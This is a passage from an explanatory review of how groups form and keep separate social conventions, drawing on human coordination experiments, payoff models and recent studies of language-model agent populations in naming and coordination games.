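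In one treatment, everyone had to interact with everyone else. In the other, players first proposed links, and two people interacted only if each had proposed a link to the other. Links were free. According to a 2019 working paper, also called *Integration and Diversity*, every player could see the symbols of all 14 others in both treatments, so marker visibility can't explain any difference between them.

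Each match was worth 4 points on a player's favourite action and 2 on the other, and players also counted themselves as one match. If everyone interacts with everyone else, the payoffs are:

| | Each circle earns | Each triangle earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone plays up** | 60 | 30 |
| **Everyone plays down** | 30 | 60 |
| **Each plays their favourite** | 32 | 28 |

All three outcomes can last, because nobody gains by switching alone. Everyone would be better off if all chose "up" than if each chose their favourite, but the triangles would gain only 2 points.

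When the researchers imposed all the links, five of the six groups settled on a single action, up. When players chose their own links, all six groups kept two actions, with circles playing up and triangles playing down. If the two treatments were equivalent, all five single-action groups would fall in the imposed treatment by chance less than 1% of the time.

The players who chose their links formed about 95 of the 105 possible links, and most of the missing ones were between a circle and a triangle. Almost everyone therefore interacted with many people who played the other action, and lost points that a single convention would have given them.

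The payoffs help explain how such similar networks had such different outcomes. Suppose everyone is linked and all the circles play up. A triangle earns 28 by playing down with the other six triangles, and would earn 18 if it switched to up alone. But if two triangles have already switched, each remaining triangle earns 20 and would earn 22 by switching too. Two early switches are therefore enough to bring all the triangles to up.

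In the first round on the imposed network, about 40% of triangles (nearly three out of seven) played up. When players chose their links, only about 10% did (less than one out of seven). So the groups started on different sides of the tipping point. *Integration and Segregation* (2017), an earlier version of the study, notes that if players simply made best replies from these starting points, they would reach different outcomes.

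It is harder to explain why the triangles started so differently. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people use links to settle a complicated coordination problem quickly. Triangles did stop changing their actions sooner when they chose their links. Over the whole game, they earned about as much as triangles on the imposed network, who failed to match in many early rounds.

A triangle who refuses a link with a circle may also be signalling an intention to play "down", but such signals cannot fully explain why groups keep two actions. When players earned 0.3 points for each link, one group formed every possible link in every round and still kept two actions. The other five groups in this treatment also kept two actions, with slightly fewer links.

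Standard theories don't explain the difference either, because each predicts the same outcome in both treatments. Goyal and colleagues show that playing up is the only stochastically stable outcome. A dislike of unequal payoffs would favour two actions, since circles earn twice as much as triangles when everyone plays up. A theory in which players reason only a few steps ahead also predicts two actions.

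To check whether the missing links mattered, the researchers gave new groups imposed networks similar to the nearly complete ones from the treatment with free links. Seven of these 12 groups kept two actions, four settled on up, and one settled on down. So a few missing links may make it easier to keep two conventions, even if nobody chose to leave them out. Choosing links may have an additional effect, but this is less certain. If it had none, all five conforming groups would still fall among the imposed networks by chance about 9% of the time.

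People separated much more when links cost points. They formed about 53 of the 105 possible links when each cost 0.5 points, and about 49, the number of pairs with the same symbol, when each cost 2 points. In both cases, people with circles and people with triangles kept different actions.

According to the abstract of the 2021 article, players who chose their links always kept different actions, whatever the links cost, but the working paper contains exceptions. When players received 0.1 points per link, three of six groups settled on up. When 12 circles faced only three triangles, the triangles could choose their links, at a cost of 2 points each, but all of them played up by the third round. If the three had played down, they could have matched only each other.

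Letting people choose their links does not always help them keep different conventions. In *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree*, a 2023 experiment with coloured networks, each player had a favourite colour and earned a 50-cent bonus if the whole network settled on it. Players did not know each other's favourites. They tended to avoid links with people who already agreed with them, and the network did not split into opposing camps. This is probably because of the bonus, since a player who wants the whole network to adopt a colour gains little by linking to people who have already chosen it. Goyal's players, by contrast, could earn points by matching a few similar people.

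### Why the experiments disagree

The results differ mostly because the studies varied in whether people had different reasons to choose one action over the other and whether they could influence whom they met.

| Experiment | Do people have different incentives? | Can they influence whom they meet? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hats (Ozaita and colleagues) | No | No | One convention |
| Shapes, equal payoffs (Efferson and colleagues) | No | Yes | One convention |
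| Shapes, different payoffs (Efferson and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Two conventions |
| All links imposed (Goyal and colleagues) | Yes | No | One convention |
| Free links (Goyal and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Two conventions |

Two conventions were the usual result only when both conditions held. However, this comparison spans three different games, and two other cases do not fit the pattern. Several of Goyal's groups kept two actions on networks that the researchers had imposed. Efferson's fixed shapes did not produce two conventions even though both conditions held. People could choose partners by shape, but shape was a poor guide to what a partner would do.

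None of these experiments both gave people different incentives and let them choose a separate action for each partner. In Rozzi's model, that combination leads each group to use its own favourite convention internally, while everyone uses one shared convention between groups. People might do the same, since a lasting preference would give them a reason, absent in the hat experiment, to pay attention to the marker.

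### Keeping a convention that already exists

The experiment with hats tested whether participants with different hat colours would spontaneously adopt different conventions, not whether an existing difference would last. An existing difference should be easier to keep, because nobody would gain by switching alone. Ozaita and colleagues suggest that a difference might have become stable if they had encouraged participants with each hat colour to start with a different action.

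They add that this would still not explain where the first difference came from. Earlier separation is one possible source, but the people in the experiment all entered one mixed group at the same time.

Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022) show in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* how strongly people can hold on to a convention linked to their identity. They recruited 805 people around the 2020 US presidential election and placed them in 68 groups of about 12. Each group was all Democrats or all Republicans, but the players did not know this. Players met at random and earned 200 points for a match and 50 for a mismatch.

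The political symbols in this experiment labeled the actions rather than the people. In some groups, the two buttons showed the symbols @ and #. In the others, one button showed a picture of a triumphant Biden and the other a triumphant Trump. The pictures had no effect on payoffs.

With neutral symbols, groups settled on a convention slowly, and their choice had no clear connection to their party. With political pictures, they settled quickly, and every Democratic group chose Biden while every Republican group chose Trump. A meaningful label thus produced the difference between groups that the hats had not. But Democrats and Republicans never met in the experiment, so it does not show what they would have done in a mixed population.

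Once a group had settled on one action, the researchers began paying about half of its members 350 points for choosing the other action, whatever their partner did. The rest kept their old payoffs, but would gain by switching if enough others did. The table shows how many people chose the other action in the final period, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Labels | People with the new incentive | People with the old payoffs |
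|---|---|---|
| **Neutral symbols** | 94% | 76% |
| **Political pictures** | 66% | 22% |

With neutral symbols, most people without the new incentive followed those who had it. Ehret and colleagues measure this with "spillover", which compares the final share of people choosing the new action (q) with the share who received the incentive (φ). When q is larger than φ, spillover is (q − φ)/(1 − φ). It averaged 0.69 with neutral symbols, meaning that 69% of the possible further change took place. With political pictures, it was slightly negative and not clearly different from zero.

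The players' existing loyalties seem to be the main reason. Players with stronger feelings for their own side and against the other were less likely to switch when the buttons had political pictures, but not when the buttons had neutral symbols. Ehret and colleagues also found some evidence that groups that settled on their first convention quickly resisted change more, whatever was on the buttons. Political pictures also helped groups settle quickly, so they may have slowed the change in two ways.

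In the groups with political pictures, people were still using both actions at the end, but the actions did not form two working conventions. People continued to meet at random, and nobody could see which players had received the new incentive. With about 44% choosing the new action and 56% the old one, random pairs would fail to match 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if everyone had chosen by coin toss.

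## What do separate conventions cost, and what do they buy?

Two conventions can last in one population even when a single convention would give everybody more matches. How many matches people lose depends on how often the groups meet and what they do when they meet.

### Counting the failed meetings

Suppose each group uses its own action with everybody. Meetings within a group then succeed, and meetings between the groups fail. Weighting each group's share of meetings with outsiders, e(1 − x) for the larger and ex for the smaller, by the group's size gives the share of all meetings that fail:

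x × e(1 − x) + (1 − x) × ex = 2ex(1 − x)

Each failure lowers both players' payoffs by δ. If the groups are equal in size and e is 0.5, a quarter of all meetings fail. If δ is also 0.5, the average payoff is 1.375 instead of 1.5.

Both groups lose the same amount in total, so each member of the smaller group loses more. In the town where x is 0.7 and e is 0.6, about 25% of meetings fail. Members of the larger group fail to match in 18% of their meetings, and members of the smaller group in 42%.

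The loss can last only while the smaller group keeps its convention. With fixed markers and equally good conventions, this requires ex < 1/2, where x is the larger group's share of the population. The share of meetings that fail is then always below 1 − x, the smaller group's share. For example, if one person in ten belongs to the smaller group, fewer than one meeting in ten can fail in the long run.

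### Why more sorting is not always better

Halving e halves the number of failures, and if the groups never meet, there are none. Separation has no disadvantage in this model because outsiders have nothing special to offer. But real groups often meet because they have different things to offer. In southwestern Madagascar, the coastal Vezo sell fish to inland Masikoro farmers and buy manioc, maize and rice from them, as Tucker, Ringen and colleagues describe in *Ethnic Markers without Ethnic Conflict* (2021).

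Suppose that meeting an outsider brings an extra benefit g, whether or not the actions match. If each group still uses its own action with everybody, the average payoff is

1 + δ + 2ex(1 − x)(g − δ)

More sorting raises this average if g is smaller than δ and lowers it if g is larger. For two equal groups with δ at 0.5 and g at 0.8, the average is 1.575 when e is 0.5 and 1.515 when e is 0.1, even though far fewer meetings fail at the lower e. If the groups could also match each other, the average at e = 0.5 would be 1.7.

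Sorting can also stop useful practices from spreading. In the model by Erten and colleagues, immigrants who rarely interact with residents do not adopt the residents' practice even if it would benefit them more.

### A separate convention for outsiders

A shared convention for interactions between groups ends the failures without reducing contact. Only one of the two groups has to adapt, as in Rozzi's model. Members of the smaller group can play B with each other and A with outsiders, while the larger group plays A with everyone.

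In the town, with δ at 0.5, this gives each member of the smaller group an extra 0.21 per meeting and each member of the larger group an extra 0.09 without any effort. The smaller group has more to gain from adapting.

Separate conventions take more effort as the number of groups grows, because each new kind of pair needs its own. In the hat experiment, most people did not learn separate habits even for two colours.

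### Learning both conventions

People can also learn both conventions and use whichever their partner knows, as travellers do when they speak two languages or carry two currencies. In *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination*, Goyal and Janssen (1997) asked whether two conventions can coexist when this flexibility carries a penalty, c.

In their example, 100 researchers stand in a line, and each meets only the two nearest people on either side. The first ten are game theorists who subscribe to electronic network A, and the other 90 are biologists who subscribe to network B. Two A users get 10 each when they meet, and two B users get 8 each. When an A user meets a B user, the A user gets 4 and the B user gets 7. Network A is therefore better if everyone has it, but B is safer. Researchers can also subscribe to both networks, in which case they get 10 − c when they meet anyone who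 has A and 8 − c when they meet anyone who has only B.

| Extra price of subscribing to both | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | A spreads until nobody uses B |
| 1 | Both last, and the two researchers at the border subscribe to both |
| Above 2 | B spreads until nobody uses A |

The researcher at the edge of the A group has two neighbours who use A and two who use B. When c is 1, this researcher earns an average of 7 with A, 7.5 with B and 8 with both. If c is low, more people near the border subscribe to both. Those behind them on the A side can then reach all their neighbours with A alone, so A advances. If c is high, nobody subscribes to both, and B advances because it is the safer choice at the border.

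For people spread continuously around a circle, Goyal and Janssen derive an exact condition. Let a and b be the payoffs for matching on A and on B, and let u and w be what the A player and the B player get when they fail to match. The two conventions can coexist if

2c(w − u) = (a − b)(b − u)

With the payoffs from the example, this gives a value of about 1.33 for c. If c is lower, the better convention takes over, and if c is higher, the safer one does. Such a precise requirement would make coexistence very unlikely, but Goyal and Janssen explain that it arises because the model treats people as a continuum, so those at the border have practically identical neighbours. When each person has four neighbours, a single researcher with both networks can keep the two groups apart for any c between 1.25 and 1.5.

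If the conventions are equally good and a mismatch lowers both players' payoffs by the same amount, both sides of the equation are zero, so it holds at any price. But Goyal and Janssen's proof that coexistence is stable does not cover this case, because it assumes that A is strictly better.

A and B can't coexist if each of the 100 researchers is equally likely to meet any other. At a price above 0.3, everyone chooses B. Below 0.3, everyone subscribes to both, then drops B because every partner now has A.

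The same thing could happen in the town. If everyone in the smaller group learned A as well as B, any of them could forget B and still match every partner, saving the effort of knowing both. A between-group convention protects B better, because as long as members of the smaller group play B whenever they see their own marker, anyone who plays A with them will fail to match. A group's convention can therefore be in more danger when its members are flexible with each other than when they are flexible with outsiders.

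### Joining two groups with different codes

So far, learning a convention has meant choosing between two known actions. In practice, groups often develop codes outsiders cannot understand. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, measured what happened when two such groups had to work together.

Students worked in pairs, which the researchers called firms. Both members had the same 16 pictures of offices. The "manager" had to describe eight of them so that the "employee" could pick them out in the right order, and both earned more if they were quick. At first, they needed long descriptions and took 249 seconds on average. By the twentieth round, they had short names for the pictures and took 48 seconds. One pair called a picture "PowerPoint", while others called it "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling".

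Weber and Camerer then combined two firms by giving one manager an employee from each. The average time jumped to 130 seconds. It was still 61 seconds in the last five of ten rounds, compared with 52 seconds in the last five rounds before the merger. All 11 merged firms were slower in their first five rounds than their members had been just before the merger. The manager's original employee also slowed down, because the manager had to give longer explanations. Control groups of three who worked together from the start were about as fast as pairs, so team size does not explain the delay.

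Before the merger, the students predicted an average of 69 seconds for the ten rounds, although they had seen both firms' previous times and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The actual average was 86 seconds, and 77% of the predictions were too low. Afterwards, the employees who had changed firms rated their new manager's competence at 4.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 6.7 for their old one. Students in the acquiring firm recognised that the newcomer had a harder task but still tended to rate the newcomer as less competent.

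Most of this loss was temporary, unlike the losses in the formula, which continue for as long as the groups keep their habits. The students could talk, wanted the same outcome and had no loyalty to "Guy hunching". The merged firms also did better from the start than beginners had, so some of what people had learned carried over. A merged firm needed one fewer manager. If all four jobs had paid the same wage, it would have cost no more per solved task than before as long as it finished within 69 seconds, which it did from the sixth round.

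### When groups rule out each other's actions

People may understand another group's convention and still refuse to follow it. In *Coordination and Culture*, Carvalho (2010) gives the example of two friends who could meet at a bar, a café or a church. One is an atheist who will not go to church, and the other is a teetotaller who will not go to a bar. They can meet only at the café, which is neither's first choice.

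Suppose meeting is worth 1 to each of them, the favourite place is worth 0.7 and the café is worth 0.1. If they meet at the café, each gets 1.1. If each goes to a favourite place alone, each gets 0.7. Someone who goes to the café alone gets 0.1, so going is worthwhile only if the other person comes more than 60% of the time. After several failed attempts, both may doubt that the other will come that often and stop going.

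Carvalho applies this reasoning to groups that recognise each other by visible markers and remember how the other group has behaved. It would take many mistaken visits to the café to restore people's confidence in it, and fewer mistakes to destroy that confidence. In the symmetric example, lasting failure to meet is the only stochastically stable outcome if people remember enough past meetings and prefer their favourite place to the café by more than half the value of meeting. This failure cannot become permanent within a single group, whose members all accept the same actions.

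Refusing to adapt can also be an advantage. If one group allows only A and another allows both actions, members of the flexible group must play A to match. In one version of the model, people can choose among three cultures without penalty: one allows only A, one allows only B, and one allows both. In the long run, the flexible culture and one restrictive culture survive. If flexible people play A with each other, everyone who prefers B joins the culture that allows only B. People from the two cultures always match when they meet, but only the flexible people adapt.

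### A minority that gains from contact

A majority can often leave it to the minority to adapt, especially if the majority controls jobs and goods. In *Sustainability of minority culture when inter-ethnic interaction is profitable*, Bunce and McElreath (2018) model a minority and a majority that gain different amounts from coordinating, to represent differences in resources and bargaining power. In their model, without other influences, the minority's norms last better if its members can freely cross the boundary between the groups but members of a powerful majority cannot.

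A boundary that the minority can cross more freely than the majority would let minority members work or trade under the majority's norms and return to a place where their own norms still apply. This would keep some of the gains from contact that complete separation would lose. If members of the majority could enter as freely, they would presumably bring their bargaining power with them, and the minority would have reason to adapt at home too.

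Bell (2018), in *The only way for minority cultural survival*, asks whether minorities need such boundaries to keep their norms. Field research in the Amazon suggests they may not. Bunce (2020), in *Field evidence for two paths to cross-cultural competence*, found evidence that people can become good at dealing with another group either as a side effect of adopting its norms or without giving up their own. In a later model, Bunce (2021) finds that minorities with a strong group identity can keep their norms by learning those of the majority.

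People who value their own convention for its own sake have a reason to keep it even when every partner knows the other one. The researchers in the example had no attachment to either network, so they dropped the worse one once everyone had both.

### Do visible differences help groups deal with each other?

If groups specialise, markers could help people find the right trading partner. Southwestern Madagascar has Masikoro farmers, Vezo fishers and the Mikea, who are known for foraging in the forest. The three groups trade, intermarry and hold rituals together. At a market, a person's dress could show what they are likely to sell or want to buy.

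Tucker and colleagues tested this idea by asking 355 adults to sort photographs of strangers by group. The adults were correct 65% of the time when the strangers wore everyday clothes, compared with 33% by chance, and about 80% of the time when the strangers deliberately posed as members of their group. For photographs of people at the market, they were correct only 59% of the time, when guessing between two groups would have given 50%. If markers helped people trade, they should have been clear there too.

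One possible reason is that showing what you need can weaken your bargaining position. Mikea people told the researchers that Masikoro traders try to trick them, and that they wear their best clothes to market to pass as Masikoro. The markers may also be partly practical, since people do not need to dress for fishing or herding when they go shopping.

Markers may be less necessary in the market, where people share a convention they can follow with anyone, whatever they do at home. Buyers and sellers throughout Madagascar follow much the same script, in which the buyer asks the price, inspects the goods and requests a little extra. When they measure out maize, both keep count by putting a grain in their mouth for every ten measures.

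The markers did not guide people's choice of workmates either. When Tucker and colleagues asked people to pick strangers for a building team, participants were no more likely to trust members of their own group than to distrust them. The groups also had similar norms and beliefs, and the researchers concluded that the markers' purpose remains unclear. Visible differences can therefore last among groups that depend on each other, but this case does not show that the differences help them trade.

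Other benefits of remaining different have more support. According to *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, business owners who keep their heritage culture may be better at serving customers from the same background and at mediating between groups. Simulations in *Minority-group incubators and majority-group reservoirs support the diffusion of climate change adaptations* suggest that minority communities can be a source of useful new practices for everyone. The groups need enough contact for these practices to spread, so this benefit supports partial separation at most.

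Sometimes different groups also need different practices. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* gives the example of a recent migrant deciding which car to buy. The right choice may depend on visa status and access to credit, so other migrants are better guides than the majority. In such cases, a single practice for everyone would be a mistake even if it made behaviour easier to predict.

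### When is one convention better?

A simpler benefit is that each group can do what it prefers. In *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (2010), some people like to be dressed at the beach and others like to be naked, but everyone cares more about matching the people they meet. In this model, both groups usually end up with the same behaviour, though separate norms can coexist.

To compare the gain with the cost, let v be the extra payoff from playing one's favourite action, and suppose the larger group prefers A and the smaller group B. If everyone played A, the smaller group would lose v at every meeting. If each group played its favourite with everybody, some meetings would fail. Separate conventions give the population a higher average payoff if

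v > 2exδ

In the town, with δ at 0.5, v would have to exceed 0.42 for separate conventions to produce a net gain across both groups. But the smaller group is better off with its own convention once v exceeds exδ, or 0.21, because it bears only half the loss from failed meetings. When v is between these two values, the smaller group's members gain from keeping B, but the larger group loses more than they gain.

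B can survive even when v is below 0.21 and the smaller group would be better off if all its members switched together, because anyone who switched alone would fail to match most of their usual partners. So the survival of a separate convention doesn't prove that its followers benefit from it.

A between-group convention can do better than either arrangement. Suppose v is 0.3, and adapting to outsiders lowers the payoff of each member of the smaller group by 0.05 per meeting.

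| Arrangement | Larger group | Smaller group | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays A | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Each group plays its favourite with everybody | 1.71 | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| Each group plays its favourite internally, and all play A between groups | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.75 |

If adapting cost more than about 0.17, it would be better for everyone to play A. But members of the smaller group who already play B with everybody would find adapting worthwhile only up to a cost of about 0.08, since they give up their favourite action whenever they match an outsider. Between those two costs, adapting would still be the best arrangement, but the smaller group would need some help, for example from the larger group, which gains 0.09 per meeting when the smaller group adapts.

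If neither group prefers one action to the other, a single convention is always at least as good as several, because everyone matches without having to recognise anybody. Several conventions become worthwhile when people care which action they use and either rarely meet outsiders or can easily adapt to them.

The smaller a group is, the more of its meetings are with outsiders and the harder it is to keep its own convention. Advani and Reich (2015), in *Melting Pot or Salad Bowl*, predict that small minorities will adopt the majority's practices. Minorities above a critical size may keep their own, and may also segregate. Data from the era of mass migration to the United States support the existence of such a threshold.

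## Do populations of language models settle on one convention?

Programs built on language models also need conventions when they work together, such as how to name files or format results. Most experiments so far leave out markers, so an agent has no information about its partners except their choices. Copies of a single model usually agree on one convention under these conditions. Agreement is much less certain when agents are not paired at random or when the population mixes model families.

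### How language models play a naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game in which people had to agree on a name for a face. Their populations had 24 agents, all copies of the same model, and ten letters served as the possible names. Each meeting had four steps:

1. A program picked two agents at random and sent each a prompt.
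2. The prompt gave the rules, the ten letters in random order, and a record of the agent's last five meetings, with both agents' choices and the points scored.
3. Each agent chose a letter without knowing the other's choice.
4. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and the program added the result to their records.

The model never changes during the game, so an agent can learn only from this record. The prompt instructs the agent to maximise its own points and does not mention a population. The agent can't tell whether it has met a partner before.

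The researchers tested three versions of Llama, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With all four models, several letters were about equally common at first, and then one displaced the rest. This took about 15 population rounds, though it took longer with Llama 2, the least advanced of the four. Populations of 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

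In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents that matched their partner in their first meeting repeated their letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, they switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time. The more common letter therefore tends to spread, as in the earlier models.

### A bias that single agents lack

All the letters would have worked equally well, but some became the convention much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Sometimes the agents already preferred one letter. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, nearly all of them started with A, and the population settled on A. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 populations still favoured some letters in the main experiment, even though their agents showed no significant preference among the ten available letters, which did not include A.

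This collective bias arose from how agents responded to their records. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, played M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in the record, an unbiased agent would play Q equally often, but the Llama agent played Q only 45% of the time. Agents with an empty record chose M 51% of the time, no different from chance, but by the third meeting they chose it 56% of the time. M then produced more matches, and its lead grew.

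*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied this bias in much larger populations. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,024 different full records. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each record, then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities. The larger the population, the more often the same word won. Above a certain size, which depended on the model and the words, it won every time, if the population could agree at all.

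Separate populations of language models therefore differ from the separate towns considered earlier, where chance decided each town's convention. Two large populations of the same model will usually adopt the same convention even if they never meet, while populations of different models may predictably adopt different ones. Given the words "her" and "his", populations of 24 Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had started with nearly identical preferences. Merging two populations that had settled on different words would create a population that starts with two conventions.

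### Are the models repeating what they have read?

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that the models may already know how such games end because of data leakage, meaning that their training text contained the answers to the test. When Barrie and Törnberg showed a model the prompt and questioned it, it recognised a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice, and predicted rapid agreement. They also argue that agreement is almost automatic in a naming game because agents discard their other words after a match.

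Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the experiment, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked several models a further question, and every model's answer assumed a single partner. The best plan in that case is to stick with the first letter that works. But if all 24 agents did this, different pairs would stick with different letters and the population would never agree, so knowing the textbook answer for two players does not explain agreement among many.

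The reply also cites results that a memorised ending would not produce. Agents who always played a different letter could overturn an established convention, although the share required ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 populations switched from one convention to another without any such agents.

On the second objection, the reply defends discarding words as a standard part of the naming game. But the original paper describes a record of the last five meetings and a prompt that offered every letter each time, so a match removed no options.

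The reply is convincing about the population as a whole. Each agent may still have learned its habit of repeating what worked from texts about games, but that habit can produce or prevent a shared convention wherever it comes from. Later experiments also weaken the idea that the models had memorised the outcome, because many populations given similar tasks did not settle on one convention.

### Networks, memory and slow agreement

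Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash in fixed networks where each could meet only three neighbours. The agents chose among ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten meetings. After about 200 meetings between pairs of agents, only a minority of the 432 runs had reached a single convention. The median run still had two or three letters in use, or had just reached one.

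This early result is weak evidence of lasting division, because 200 rounds gave each agent only about 25 meetings. The runs continued for 1,600 rounds, and the table shows how often partners matched in the last 50, which are more informative. In the clustered networks, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call centralized, an agent's neighbours were more often neighbours of each other, or the routes across the network were longer.

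| Meetings remembered | Less clustered networks | More clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| **5** | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| **10** | 85.2% | 89.1% |

More conventions survived in both kinds of network when agents had longer memories, probably because agents kept responding to choices that their neighbours had since abandoned. More conventions also survived in clustered networks. In Morris's terms, a tightly connected group is cohesive enough to keep its own letter, and the agents who link it to other groups more often fail to match.

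With a memory of ten, agents in clustered networks matched more often than those in the other networks, yet the population as a whole used more letters. Someone who measured only the match rate could easily overlook this division. These runs reached their final number of conventions after about 190 rounds on average, so more time would probably not have led the agents to a single convention.

Limiting who meets whom can also have the opposite effect. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the recorded probabilities of four models to simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 agents. They tested each model on eleven pairs of words, and in 42 of the 44 combinations, every population reached agreement on every network.

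The two exceptions were Llama 3.1 populations choosing between "young" and "old" or between "more" and "less". When any agent could meet any other, these populations never agreed in simulations of up to 100,000 population rounds, each with as many meetings as there were agents. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, every population choosing between "young" and "old" settled on one of them, usually within about 80 rounds. Populations choosing between "more" and "less" still failed to agree, except in a tenth of the runs with 1,000 agents.

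Passaro and colleagues then reshuffled the links before every meeting, so that agents had the same number of neighbours as before but different ones. The agreement on "young" or "old" disappeared. Meeting the same few partners repeatedly had evidently helped neighbours agree, and their agreement could then spread.

In the populations that never agreed, both words stayed in use. These populations had not split into two groups with a convention each, because nothing kept one set of agents apart from another. Earlier arguments that such mixtures would not last depend on agents choosing whatever works best against the behaviour they have seen. Llama's responses to its record presumably depart from this too often for the population to settle on either word.

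The wording of a prompt may sometimes delay agreement. In De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, one agent proposes a word, and the other sees its own list of words and answers yes or no. After a yes, both agents keep only the proposed word. Populations of 150 agents usually agreed, but when the model's output was least random, those built on Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model, had not agreed after 175,000 meetings. These agents often rejected words they already knew, and their lists grew to more than 30 words.

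The agents were prompted to say whether to add the word to the list, and "no" is a sensible answer if the word is already there. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that another prompt wording could change how often agents accept a word, but they did not test one. The abstract's claim that consensus is always reached does not fit the Phi-3 result.

### Pairing agents by hidden similarity

The program that runs a group of agents can also decide which of them talk to each other. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) tested what happens when the program pairs agents with similar preferences. Ten agents chose among ten meaningless labels, such as "sol" and "vel", for 200 rounds. Depending on the run, they remembered none of their past meetings, the last three or the last ten. The models, at 1.1 to 32 billion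 parameters, were much smaller than today's leading models.

The program read the probabilities that each agent's model assigned to the ten labels. For two agents with probabilities p and q, it calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance:

D(p, q) = √[½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m)], where m = (p + q)/2

Here KL(p‖m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p differs from the average m. D is zero if two agents have identical preferences and grows as their preferences diverge. In the next round, the program paired only agents whose distance was below a threshold, usually 0.25.

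This rule can turn a temporary difference into a permanent one. Suppose two groups' preferences centre on points 0.6 apart, and each agent is within 0.1 of its own group's centre. Agents from different groups are then at least 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4 apart, so the program never pairs them. Agents see only their own group's label, as when e = 0 in the earlier models, except that here the program sorts them directly by their behavioural tendencies.

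The agents could not see this similarity, because their records showed past labels and rewards but not a partner's probabilities, model or group. The similarity was therefore not a marker, and agents could not treat similar partners differently from others. A visible model name would let them do so.

Saab and Abdallah's main experiment mixed six agents from two generations of Qwen, two Yi agents and two TinyLlama agents. They compared four ways of pairing agents to separate the effect of meeting similar partners from that of meeting fewer partners. Consensus here means that all ten agents chose the same label in the last round.

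| Who meets whom | Runs ending in consensus | Pairs of agents with the same final label |
|---|---|---|
| Only similar agents meet | 21 of 189 | 33% |
| The same agents take part, but with random partners | 31 of 189 | 39% |
| The same number of conversations, with random agents and partners | 78 of 189 | 61% |
| Everyone takes part, with partners as similar as possible | 0 of 27 | 25% |

In a third of the runs in each row, agents had no memory, and none of those runs reached consensus. Among the runs with memory, 17%, 25% and 62% reached consensus under the first three rules, respectively. None of the 21 populations that reached consensus under similarity pairing stayed in agreement throughout the last 20 rounds.

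Most of the difference between 21 and 78 successes came from which agents took part. The similarity rule formed fewer than three of the five possible pairs per round and often left the same agents out. The longest time an agent went without a partner averaged 133 rounds, compared with 20 when the program spread the same number of conversations at random. Giving the same participants random partners added only ten successes, while spreading the conversations more evenly added another 47.

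But similarity pairing can keep a population divided even if everyone takes part, as the last row shows. Stronger evidence comes from 126 runs with memory in which all ten agents were Qwen2.5-32B. The similarity rule paired every agent in every round, and they never reached consensus, even briefly. With random partners, agents using the same model always reached a lasting consensus.

Populations of only TinyLlama agents still reached consensus under the rule in 45 of 189 runs, because their preferences sometimes converged before the groups had drifted too far apart. When the program instead sought out pairs from different groups, the mixed population reached consensus in 14 of 18 runs with memory.

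In each of 72 runs without similarity pairing, populations of Qwen2.5-14B reached consensus and later lost it. This model gave too much weight to its latest meeting. After four meetings with one label and then one with another, it favoured the newest label 69% of the time, compared with 3% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

Agreement is not always desirable. When six Qwen agents answered difficult multiple-choice questions with random pairing, they agreed unanimously on the correct answer in 14% of runs and on a wrong answer in 28%. Similarity pairing reduced these figures to 8% and 18%, and the average share of correct answers hardly changed.

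### Why model families may start apart

In the first round, an agent has no record, so its choice depends on its model's defaults. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues studied these defaults in more than 20 models. In tacit coordination, players must match each other's choices without communicating, and they often do so by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to everybody. The researchers used questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment.

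One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. When asked to match a partner, people overwhelmingly chose money, and two random participants would have matched about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and would have matched about 54% of the time. Another question offered 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People tended to pick 2000 when guessing a partner's choice, while many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime among them.

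Each of these choices has a reason, but the reasons help only if both partners find the same choice obvious. Models from the same family matched substantially better than models from a mixture of families, because their answers varied less. Agents from different families can therefore fail to match even if each would usually match a copy of itself.

More reasoning did not reliably improve matching. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor way to match a partner whose list is in a different order. Matching improved when models were asked to choose as a person from Nottingham would, presumably because this gave them a common point of reference.

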